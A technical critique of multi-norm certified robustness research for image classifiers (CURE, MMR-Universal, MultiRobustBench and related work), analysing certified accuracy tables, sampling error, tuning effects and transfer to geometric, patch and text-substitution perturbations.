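The table does not isolate the effect of the added l1 ball, because some networks also changed between versions. For example, the l2-trained MNIST network went from 63.0% to 94.5% certified accuracy in its own norm at the same radius, which must be due to retraining or different verifier settings. The TinyImageNet sample seems to have changed too. All but one of the first version's certified accuracies fit a sample of 199 images, while the later version used 170.

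Three CIFAR-10 networks, CURE-Max, CURE-Scratch and CURE-Finetune, can be compared directly because their clean, l-infinity and l2 accuracies are the same in both versions. They are presumably the same networks with an l1 check added. The l1 check lowered their union accuracy by 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0 points respectively, and for CURE-Finetune it changed the result on none of the 1,000 images. At this budget, adding l1 therefore lowers union accuracy only slightly for networks already certified in the other two norms, whereas at the larger MNIST budget l1 is the weakest norm for every CURE network.

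### What the smaller budget hides

At (2/255, 0.25, 0.5) on CIFAR-10, union accuracy is practically the same as l-infinity accuracy, so multi-norm training has little gap to close. The next table adds clean accuracy and the other variants. Each cell gives clean accuracy / union certified accuracy in percent.

| Training | MNIST (0.1, 0.5, 1.0) | CIFAR-10 (2/255, 0.25, 0.5) | CIFAR-100 (2/255, 0.25, 0.5) |
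|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 99.2 / 94.9 | 79.2 / 60.3 | 39.7 / 14.8 |
| CURE-Joint | 99.2 / 97.2 | 79.4 / 56.2 | 42.5 / 26.0 |
| CURE-Max | 99.3 / 96.8 | 77.6 / 60.0 | 40.7 / 22.6 |
| CURE-Random | 99.2 / 96.9 | 78.4 / 58.9 | 41.3 / 27.0 |
| CURE-Finetune | 99.1 / 96.5 | 78.0 / 59.7 | not reported |
| CURE-Scratch | 99.2 / 97.5 | 76.0 / 61.2 | 40.4 / 30.4 |

At the smaller CIFAR-10 budget, four of the five CURE variants score below the l-infinity network on the union. The fifth, CURE-Scratch, scores 0.9 points above it but loses 3.2 points of clean accuracy. Jiang and colleagues write in the caption to these results that CURE consistently beats single-norm training by significant margins on all datasets, which holds at their larger CIFAR-10 budget but not at this one.

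On CIFAR-100, however, every CURE variant beats the l-infinity network on both measures, even though the image size and radii are the same as for CIFAR-10, so the budget alone does not determine which network does better. The result differs because the l-infinity network is much weaker in l2 on CIFAR-100. It has l2 certificates for 16.0% of the images and l-infinity certificates for 26.4%, whereas on CIFAR-10 its l2 accuracy was the higher of the two. It is unclear why the order reverses. The published list of training settings has no entry for CIFAR-100, so the l-infinity networks for the two datasets may have been trained quite differently.

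A union gain can come from two sources. The new network may have more l-infinity certificates, or fewer of the images with an l-infinity certificate may lack one for l1 or l2. The split of the union error described earlier separates the two:

| Dataset and budget | Union gain (points) | From more l-infinity certificates | From fewer gaps in the other norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (0.1, 0.5, 1.0), Scratch | 2.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
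| CIFAR-10 (2/255, 0.25, 0.5), Scratch | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255, 0.5, 1.0), Finetune | 25.8 | −6.1 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (2/255, 0.25, 0.5), Scratch | 15.6 | 4.2 | 11.4 |

Only the last column measures the improvement that multi-norm training is meant to produce. On CIFAR-10, that improvement is zero at the smaller budget. At the larger budget it exceeds the total gain, because CURE-Finetune lost some l-infinity certificates in exchange for the others.

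CURE-Scratch's 4.2-point lead in l-infinity on CIFAR-100 is suspicious. A network trained for l-infinity alone should do at least as well in that norm as one also trained for l2, yet it is certified on 26.4% of the images and CURE-Scratch on 30.6%. Similarly, on TinyImageNet the l-infinity network reaches 19.4% in its own norm, while CURE-Random reaches 23.5% on the union and therefore at least 23.5% in l-infinity. At least 4.1 points of the 10.6-point gain there thus come from l-infinity itself. Training on l2 as well might help by acting as regularization, but a poorly tuned baseline would produce the same pattern.

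### Sampling error

A certified accuracy measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share certified. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results use 1,000 images, so most of CURE's union accuracies on CIFAR-10 have a standard error of about 1.5 points and a 95% interval of about ±3 points. All certified accuracies for CIFAR-100 are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 images and a standard error of about 2 points.

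The evidence is weakest on TinyImageNet, where the comparison used only 170 images. CURE-Random's score of 23.5% has a standard error of 3.3 points and a 95% interval of about 17% to 30%. Another CURE network in the same comparison scored 22.4%. The difference is two images, 40 against 38, which is too small to rank the two networks.

The standard errors are too pessimistic for a comparison on the same images, because an image that both networks pass or both fail says nothing about which is better. What counts is the number of images on which they disagree. CURE-Scratch leads the l-infinity network by nine images at the smaller CIFAR-10 budget:

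- If the two disagree on only those nine, a split of nine to zero between equally good networks would occur about once in 250 samples.
- If they disagree on 49, the split is 29 to 20, and a split at least that uneven would occur about once in four.

Separately trained networks probably disagree on far more than nine images, so the 0.9-point gain is weak evidence of an improvement. The per-image verdicts would settle the question, and the evaluation must have produced them to compute the union.

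The same reasoning supports the larger gains. On TinyImageNet, the l-infinity network has union certificates for 22 images and CURE-Random for 40. Even if no image were certified for both networks, chance alone would produce such an uneven split in only about 3% of samples. The gains of 25.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 32.0 points on MNIST correspond to 258 and 320 images, far more than sampling could explain.

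These calculations account only for the choice of test images. Training with a different random seed would give a somewhat different network, and Jiang and colleagues report one run per method.

### Can the two papers be ranked against each other?

On CIFAR-10, MMR-Universal has a union certified accuracy of 35.4% and CURE-Scratch 61.2%, both with an l-infinity radius of 2/255. These percentages are not directly comparable because the other radii differ. CURE-Scratch's l2 radius is 2.5 times MMR-Universal's, while MMR-Universal's l1 radius is four times CURE-Scratch's, so neither union of perturbations contains the other. Each network was also trained for its own budget.

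Some rankings are still possible, because a certificate for one perturbation set also covers every subset of it. On MNIST, the smaller CURE budget has the same l-infinity and l1 radii as MMR-Universal's budget and a larger l2 radius. CURE-Scratch's 97.5% is therefore a lower bound on its certified accuracy at the MMR-Universal budget, where MMR-Universal cannot exceed 87.6%. CURE-Scratch is more robust at that budget, and a better verifier could not reverse the order.

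On CIFAR-10, the methods can be ranked at only one of the two budgets. MMR-Universal's l-infinity accuracy at 2/255 is exactly 36.2% on the images tested, so its union accuracy cannot be higher at any budget with that radius. CURE-Scratch is clearly ahead at (2/255, 0.25, 0.5), with 61.2%. The order is unknown at (2/255, 0.1, 2), where CURE-Scratch would need l1 certificates at radius 2. That is four times the radius in the table, and its training never included an l1 attack.

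These comparisons rank finished networks, not training methods. CURE uses a seven-layer network, while MMR-Universal uses a much smaller one, with 16 and 32 filters in its two convolutional layers. CURE also benefits from several years of progress in initialization, training schedules and verification. Comparing the methods would require training the same architecture with both and certifying the results with the same verifier at both budgets. This is feasible because Croce and Hein published their code.

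### The distance to accuracy under attack

Networks trained only to withstand attacks reach higher union scores than networks trained for certification. Jiang and Singh report up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 for RAMP, their adversarial training method, at (8/255, 0.5, 12). The best certified score at (8/255, 0.5, 1.0) is 29.3%, from CURE-Finetune.

RAMP's l1 radius is twelve times CURE's, and the other two radii are the same. RAMP's union therefore contains CURE's, so a RAMP network's true robust accuracy would be at least as high at CURE's budget. If the attacks found nearly every weakness, the 24-point difference understates how far certified training lags behind.

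RAMP's 53.3% accuracy under attack exceeds even the 40.2% that CURE-Finetune scores on unaltered images. A better verifier could not close that gap, because a misclassified image can never be certified, so CURE-Finetune's certified accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy. However, a new attack might lower RAMP's 53.3%, while none can lower CURE-Finetune's certified 29.3% on the images tested.

### Tuning can matter more than the method

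Kaulen and colleagues argue that it is misleading to compare certified training methods using one configuration of each, as is usually done. A method can usually gain certified accuracy by giving up clean accuracy, so a single configuration shows only one of the possible trade-offs. They compare Pareto fronts instead. A configuration is on the front if no other is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

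The fronts came from an automated search, run three times per method and benchmark with 100 configurations each time. The search varied all the settings together, including the learning rate, the length of the warm-up and the radius used in training. Verifying all 300 networks completely would have taken too much computation, so the search scored them with fast, incomplete verifiers. Only the most promising configurations were then verified completely, with alpha-beta-CROWN.

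Nearly all the previously published configurations were worse on both measures than one the search found. CROWN-IBP, an older method that uses tighter bounds than IBP during part of the training, gained almost six points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Much of the apparent progress since CROWN-IBP therefore came from better tuning.

The same could be true of multi-norm training. CURE's l-infinity baseline mostly follows the original SABR settings and is certified in l-infinity on 60.3% of the CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues retuned SABR and got 64.44%, with a clean accuracy of 80.15%. They did not verify the network in l1 or l2. But if nearly all the images certified in l-infinity are also certified in l1 and l2, as they are for CURE's baseline, the network's union accuracy at (2/255, 0.25, 0.5) would be about 64%. That would be three points higher than CURE-Scratch,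 with four points more clean accuracy and no multi-norm training. Verifying this one network in l1 and l2 would be an informative test that takes little compute.

At the larger budget, tuning is unlikely to close the baseline's 25.8-point gap. The baseline lacks l1 and l2 certificates there, and the gap is much larger than any improvement Kaulen and colleagues found. Still, nobody tuned the l-infinity network for union accuracy, which might favour different settings. The older comparison has the same imbalance, because Croce and Hein searched over four settings of MMR-Universal for each dataset but took most of the competing networks ready-made from an earlier paper, where the aim was robustness in one norm.

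At (8/255, 0.5, 1.0), none of CURE-Random, CURE-Scratch and CURE-Finetune is better than another on both clean accuracy and union accuracy. CURE-Max and the l-infinity network are worse than CURE-Random on both. CURE-Finetune's union accuracy is 3.0 points higher than CURE-Scratch's, but its clean accuracy is 9.3 points lower, a trade many users would refuse. At the smaller CIFAR-10 budget, the l-infinity network is better on both measures than CURE-Max, CURE-Random and CURE-Finetune.

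Kaulen and colleagues got worse results when they chose settings on validation images. This is a reason for caution about union results too, since CURE's alignment weight and the choice among its variants both rest on union accuracies from the same evaluation. Some of the drop may come from training on fewer images, because the validation set took a fifth of the training images and they may not have been returned to the training set afterward.

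### What a better evaluation would contain

Kaulen and colleagues studied only l-infinity and caution that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of perturbation. Their procedure does carry over, with union accuracy taking the place of l-infinity accuracy. Applied to several norms, it would require:

- the same number of tuning trials for every method, including single-norm networks tuned for union accuracy
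- settings chosen on validation images, and final results on test images that played no part in the choice
- a front of clean accuracy against union certified accuracy for each method
- at least two budgets, one of them large enough that the l-infinity certificates do not settle the union on their own
- attack results in every norm on the same images, so that readers can tell vulnerable images from undecided ones
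- the verifier's time limit, the number of images and the verdict for each image and norm
- repeated training runs for any difference of a few points

The main obstacle is computing time. At 1,000 seconds per image and norm, certifying one network on 1,000 images in three norms could take up to 833 hours. A limit of 100 seconds reduces the maximum to 83 hours, and the actual time would be lower because misclassified images need no verification and many certificates take only moments. For l-infinity on CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues found that the shorter limit left the fronts unchanged, but TinyImageNet needed 250 seconds. Verification is less mature for l1 and l2, so a short limit might distort those results more. A pilot run on a few hundred images with both limits would test this.

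## Perturbations outside the union: rotations, patches and attacks nobody listed

All the results so far concern perturbations within the budget. An attacker can also rotate an image, warp it or paste a small square over part of it, and most such changes lie outside all three balls.

If a CIFAR-10 image is black on its left half and white on its right, shifting it sideways by a fraction s of a pixel with linear interpolation changes one column of 32 pixels. Each pixel changes by s in all three colour channels, so 96 values change in total. At radii (8/255, 0.5, 1.0), the shifted image stays in the l-infinity ball up to s = 0.03 and in the l2 ball up to s = 0.05. A 10-degree rotation moves the midpoint of each side by about 2.7 pixels, so a union certificate covers almost none of that rotation. Multi-norm training might still make a network more robust to rotations, but that has to be tested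 separately.

### An average over perturbation types

Jiang and colleagues call the quantity they test generalized certified robustness (GCR). Let T_1, ..., T_J be perturbation sets that played no part in training, and let c_j(x) = 1 if the network classifies x correctly and a verifier has a certificate for T_j. Then:

GCR = average over x of [ (1/J) · Σ c_j(x) ]

Like the average over norms, this score can be high even if a network fails one perturbation type completely. On MNIST, the l-infinity-trained network averages 63.4% over four geometric tests, and it would still average 58.2% if it lost every certificate for shifts, one of the four. The definition also includes patches, but the paper reports those separately and averages only the geometric tests.

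### Geometric changes on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

The CIFAR-10 networks are the ones trained for (8/255, 0.5, 1.0), and a verifier called FGV certified them for three sets of changes. The third set combines rotation by up to 1 degree with scaling by up to 1%, contrast changes of up to 1% and brightness changes of up to 0.001. Certified accuracy in percent:

| Network | Average | Rotation ±10° | Rotation ±2° and shear ±2% | Four small changes |
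|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE-Joint | 34.9 | 35.0 | 41.4 | 28.2 |
| CURE-Random | 34.1 | 35.1 | 40.9 | 26.2 |
| CURE-Scratch | 32.9 | 34.2 | 39.6 | 24.9 |
| CURE-Max | 32.0 | 33.7 | 39.0 | 23.3 |
| l-infinity only | 28.1 | 27.8 | 33.2 | 23.3 |
| l2 only | 12.2 | 36.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All four CURE variants average higher than the l-infinity network, and CURE-Joint's lead of 6.8 points is the gain quoted in the abstract. If the tests used 1,000 images, as the lp evaluation did, CURE-Joint certifies between 49 and 82 more images than the l-infinity network in each test. Sampling error would not easily explain a gap that large, although the comparison is still between one training run and another.

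CURE-Scratch ranks third on average among the CURE variants, although Jiang and colleagues call it the best in the caption to these results. They also cite its 0.9-point lead over CURE-Max as evidence that bound alignment and gradient projection improve generalized robustness, but CURE-Joint and CURE-Random score higher than CURE-Scratch without either technique.

Higher union accuracy doesn't come with higher geometric accuracy among these variants either. CURE-Scratch has the highest union accuracy of the four, at 26.3%, and CURE-Joint has the second lowest, at 21.4%. The geometric averages instead follow the order of the l1 certified accuracies, from 38.6% for CURE-Joint down to 3.8% for the l-infinity network. The l2 network is an exception, with by far the highest l1 certified accuracy but the lowest geometric average. Six networks are too few to establish what causes the transfer, but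 they don't support the paper's statement that better union robustness leads to better generalized robustness.

Some of these figures probably reflect the verifier more than the network. The l2 network has certificates for every rotation up to 10 degrees on 36.6% of the images, and those certificates also cover rotations up to 2 degrees. Adding a shear of 2%, which moves any point in the image by at most about a third of a pixel, reduces the share to zero. So small a change is unlikely to make the network vulnerable on every image. The l-infinity network also does worse on the four small changes than on rotations ten times as large. Bounds often become looser when several changes can vary at once, so the number of changes in a test may matter more than their size. Attack results on the same sets would help distinguish loose bounds from real vulnerability, but the paper reports none.

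On MNIST, the tests cover rotation by up to 30 degrees, shifts of up to two pixels, and two combinations of smaller changes. The l-infinity network, the single-norm baseline, averages 63.4%. CURE-Scratch (64.0%) and CURE-Joint (63.8%) average higher, while CURE-Random (63.2%) and CURE-Max (61.5%) average lower. CURE-Scratch gains 3.4 points on shifts but loses 3.6 on rotation. A difference of 0.6 points in one run does not justify the caption's description of the improvement as significant.

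### Patches

In the patch test, the attacker may replace a square of 2 by 2 pixels anywhere in the image with any values. The square fits in 729 positions on MNIST and 961 on CIFAR-10, so the perturbation set is a union of boxes, like the l0 ball discussed earlier, but with few enough members to check one by one. Certified accuracy in percent:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| CURE-Random | 16.0 | 72.8 |
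| CURE-Scratch | 10.1 | 77.4 |
| CURE-Joint | 0.2 | 68.5 |
| CURE-Max | 0.1 | 65.8 |
| l-infinity only | 0.0 | 68.9 |
| l2 only | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The size of the patch relative to the training budget may explain much of the difference between the datasets. On MNIST, the patch changes four values, so its l2 norm is at most 2 and its l1 norm at most 4, twice the corresponding radii in the budget (0.3, 1.0, 2.0). On CIFAR-10, it changes twelve values, so its l2 norm can reach about 3.5, roughly 25 times the l2 radius in the budget given in the caption (1/255, 36/255, 72/255). The paper otherwise uses that budget for TinyImageNet. If the caption is right, these CIFAR-10 networks also differ from the ones in the geometric tests.

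The gains of 8.5 points on MNIST and 16.0 on CIFAR-10 come from two different variants, as with the union results. On CIFAR-10, CURE-Joint and CURE-Max have almost no patch certificates, although CURE-Joint was the best network in the geometric tests. Training on both norms is therefore not enough to make a network provably robust to patches.

### Why any of this should transfer

Jiang and colleagues hypothesize that lp-bounded formulations can approximate or parameterize many other perturbations. This is true for the smallest changes in the tests. If a contrast change multiplies every value by at most 1.01, it and the brightness change together move no value by more than 0.011, well inside an l-infinity ball of radius 8/255, or 0.031. Rotations and patches need another explanation.

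As further evidence, the paper compares each network's output bounds with those of networks trained on geometric changes, and measures how much the bounds overlap. The overlap is higher for CURE-Scratch than for the l-infinity network in all three CIFAR-10 settings:

- rotation: 0.277 against 0.141
- rotation and shear: 0.789 against 0.723
- four small changes: 0.892 against 0.791

But more overlap does not mean higher certified accuracy. CURE-Scratch overlaps most with the geometric network on the four small changes, where it gains only 1.6 points over the l-infinity network. It overlaps least on rotation alone, where it gains 6.4 points. The calculation also uses the largest overlap in each batch, which may not be typical of the other images.

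### Training on geometric changes and testing on the union

Jiang and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They took CIFAR-10 networks from certified geometric training (CGT) and certified them at (2/255, 0.25, 0.5), in percent:

| Trained on | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±10° | 1.6 | 22.8 | 38.0 | 1.6 |
| Rotation ±2° and shear ±2% | 32.2 | 22.8 | 38.0 | 18.1 |
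| Four small changes | 33.2 | 22.8 | 38.0 | 21.5 |
| CURE-Scratch | 61.2 | 67.7 | 74.6 | 61.2 |

Geometric training clearly gives less lp robustness than lp training does. The result is weaker evidence for training on several norms, because the network trained for l-infinity alone already reaches a union accuracy of 60.3% at this budget. CURE-Scratch leads the best CGT network by 39.7 points, but it leads this single-norm network by only 0.9.

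Three networks trained on different changes are very unlikely to match to a tenth of a point in both l2 and l1 accuracy, so those two columns may contain a copying error. The l-infinity column is enough to rank the networks, since none of the three CGT networks can exceed 33.2% on the union. The paper does not give the CGT networks' clean accuracy or their certified accuracy on geometric changes. Without the geometric figures, readers cannot tell how far CURE's 35% on rotations falls short of what training on rotations achieves.

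### Text classification under attack

Jiang and colleagues also applied their method to BERT, a language model, on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. A sentence has no pixels to change by small amounts, so the training works on the network's internal representation of it. The tests used two attacks, PWWS and TextFooler, which replace words with near-synonyms. Accuracy under attack in percent:

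| Training | PWWS | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 16.8 | 9.4 |
| l2 only | 15.2 | 10.0 |
| FLAT, an adversarial training method | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| CURE-Max | 24.0 | 15.6 |
| CURE-Scratch | 28.4 | 17.6 |

These are attack results, not certificates, and the paper says that full certification of such models is currently infeasible. The word replacements need not stay inside any lp ball around the internal representation, so the results also don't measure union accuracy, although the paper puts them under that heading. With two classes of roughly equal size, always answering "positive" gives about 50% accuracy under any attack. CURE-Scratch has higher accuracy than the other networks here, but it is well below 50%.

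### The case for lp certificates

The modest transfer matters for a wider dispute over whether ℓp balls deserve so much research. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes the common objections that the ℓp attacker is too weak, because real attackers do not keep their changes within a norm bound, and too strong, because few of them can set every pixel of the input.

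They answer that lp robustness is a minimal requirement, because a network that changes its prediction in response to invisible noise is unfit for security-critical use, whatever else it withstands. A certificate also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay in the ball. They prove that if changes within the ball never alter the true class, a network's accuracy against any attacker confined to the ball is at least its certified accuracy on the same distribution of images. The proof uses nothing specific to a single ball, so it also applies to a union.

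It also carries over to rotations and patches, provided that they leave the true class unchanged. This weakens another of their arguments, that nobody can formally specify when two images have the same meaning. A second network could judge the similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. That is a good reason to certify only exactly defined sets, but "all rotations up to 10 degrees" is as exact as an lp ball, and the tests above certify it. The argument supports defining the perturbation set in advance, but it doesn't settle which sets to include.

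Mangal and colleagues further call lp robustness the bedrock for other kinds, for two reasons:

- The methods carry over. A verifier can treat the rotation angle as the input and require it to lie in a ball, which for a single angle is just an interval.
- Robustness itself may carry over, and they cite experiments in which better lp robustness came with better robustness to other changes.

The first reason is sound, but it concerns the tools and does not make a pixel-space certificate valid for rotations. Jiang and colleagues say their results confirm the bedrock claim. Those results bear on the second reason. For geometric changes, they support it on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on MNIST. In the CIFAR-10 patch test, they support it for only two of the four CURE variants.

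A certificate can give false confidence if a system computes it while in use. Mangal and colleagues describe systems that reject any input the verifier can't certify. Suppose an attacker rotates a photograph of a cat until the network classifies it as a dog. The verifier may well certify the rotated image, because small changes to it still give the answer "dog", and the system would then accept the wrong answer as certified.

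### 180 attacks on sixteen networks

The opposing case starts with tests against a wider range of attacks. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. The types include colour shifts, elastic distortions, and attacks bounded by the three lp norms or by a measure of perceived similarity. The benchmark uses only attacks, so it contains no certificates.

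It scores each network by its competitiveness ratio:

ratio for one attack = 100 · (network's accuracy under the attack) / (accuracy of a specialist)

The specialist is a ResNet-18 trained on that attack alone, and its accuracy is averaged over three runs. If the specialist reaches 50% and the network reaches 25%, the ratio is 50%. The benchmark ranks networks by their average ratio over all 180 attacks and, separately, by their lowest ratio.

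The highest average score was 67.76, and the highest worst-case score was 3.30. Because no specialist reaches 100% accuracy, a ratio of 3.30 means an accuracy below 3.3%, while random guessing among ten classes would give 10%. A later position paper by some of the same researchers reports this ratio as "3.3% robustness", as if it were an accuracy.

Networks trained on all three lp norms ranked first and third by average score. The second-place network, which scored 65.44, was trained on l2 alone with a million additional synthetic images. It beat a three-norm network trained without extra data, which scored 63.54, so the ranking does not isolate the benefit of training on several norms. The ranking also favours networks trained on lp attacks, because a third of the attacks are of that type. None of the top three networks by worst-case score was trained on the lp union.

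Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist. The best network averaged a ratio of 38.48 on elastic distortions and 50.35 on StAdv, which shifts pixels by small, optimized amounts. More training images raised the average ratio but left the worst case about the same, and longer training lowered the worst case by reducing robustness to elastic distortions. Better robustness to known attacks therefore did not reliably improve robustness to the most damaging attack.

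The 3.30 figure is limited because it is a minimum over attack strengths as well as types. A network trained for an l2 radius of 0.5 can fail at a much larger l2 radius, and that failure would count the same as one against an unfamiliar attack. The benchmark shows that every network had a severe weakness somewhere, but the separate results for each attack type are needed to show that spatial changes are a particular problem.

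Dai and colleagues also distinguish three levels of defender knowledge. Training covers every attack in the test under full knowledge, only some of them under partial knowledge, and none of them under no knowledge. CURE's union accuracy is already a partial-knowledge result by this classification, because its training leaves out l1. Its patch and rotation tests belong to the no-knowledge setting.

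### Updating a network when a new attack appears

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, conclude that no fixed list will do, because researchers and attackers keep finding new types. They propose that a defence should also specify how to repair the network after deployment. Their definition of adversarial resilience has four conditions:

1. The error on known attacks stays below a threshold δ_k.
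2. The error on a new attack stays below a looser threshold δ_u.
3. Within a time Δt, an updated network brings the error on the new attack down to δ_k as well.
4. The error on unaltered inputs stays low throughout.

In the hardest version, the defender sees the altered inputs but not the originals or the correct labels. An attacker could then feed in misleading examples to damage the update. The simpler version, continual adaptive robustness, assumes the defender learns how the new attack works, for instance from a published paper, and can generate examples of it from the training data.

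The proposal fits how people maintain other security software. But until the update arrives, the only protection against a new attack is whatever δ_u requires, and the definition does not set δ_u. A defender who tolerates 100% error against new attacks meets the second condition automatically. Certificates for the known sets remain useful because they can verify the first condition without depending on how strong the tested attacks are.

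Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, turned the simpler version into a training method. They train a network on one attack for 100 epochs, then fine-tune it for 10 epochs whenever a new attack appears. Fine-tuning on the new attack alone tends to reduce robustness to the old ones. To limit this, they add a penalty equal to λ times the largest l2 distance the attack can move the logits from their values on the clean image.

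Their theoretical argument bounds the gap between the losses under two attacks, where attack 1 is the more damaging:

L_1 − L_2 ≤ M · average of [ d_1(x) + d_2(x) ] + D

Here d_i(x) is the largest distance that attack i can move the logits, M limits how fast the loss changes with the logits, and D allows for sampling error. The d_2 term is unnecessary if attack 2 may leave the image unchanged, as lp attacks may. The worst-case loss under attack 2 is then at least the clean loss, so the gap is at most M times the average of d_1, plus the sampling term. Penalizing d_2, the distance for the weaker attack, does not lower this tighter bound. A new attack is usually the more damaging one, because the network has not trained on it, so the theorem gives little reason to expect that a penalty on a known attack will help against an unknown one.

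In experiments, the penalty raised union accuracy under attack by 5.48 points across l2 attacks, StAdv and ReColor (an attack that shifts colours), compared with the same procedure without it. In separate tests of the fine-tuning stage, the gain was up to 7.85 points. Using random noise instead of an optimized attack also helped during initial training and takes less computation, but Dai and colleagues found that fine-tuning preserved robustness only with the attack-based penalty.

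CURE-Finetune already resembles one step of this process with certified training, since it starts from an l-infinity network and adds l2. Each certificate applies to one set of weights, so updating a certified defence for a new attack invalidates all its earlier certificates, including those for perturbation types that the update did not concern. The recovery time Δt would therefore have to include running the verifier again for every perturbation set on the list.
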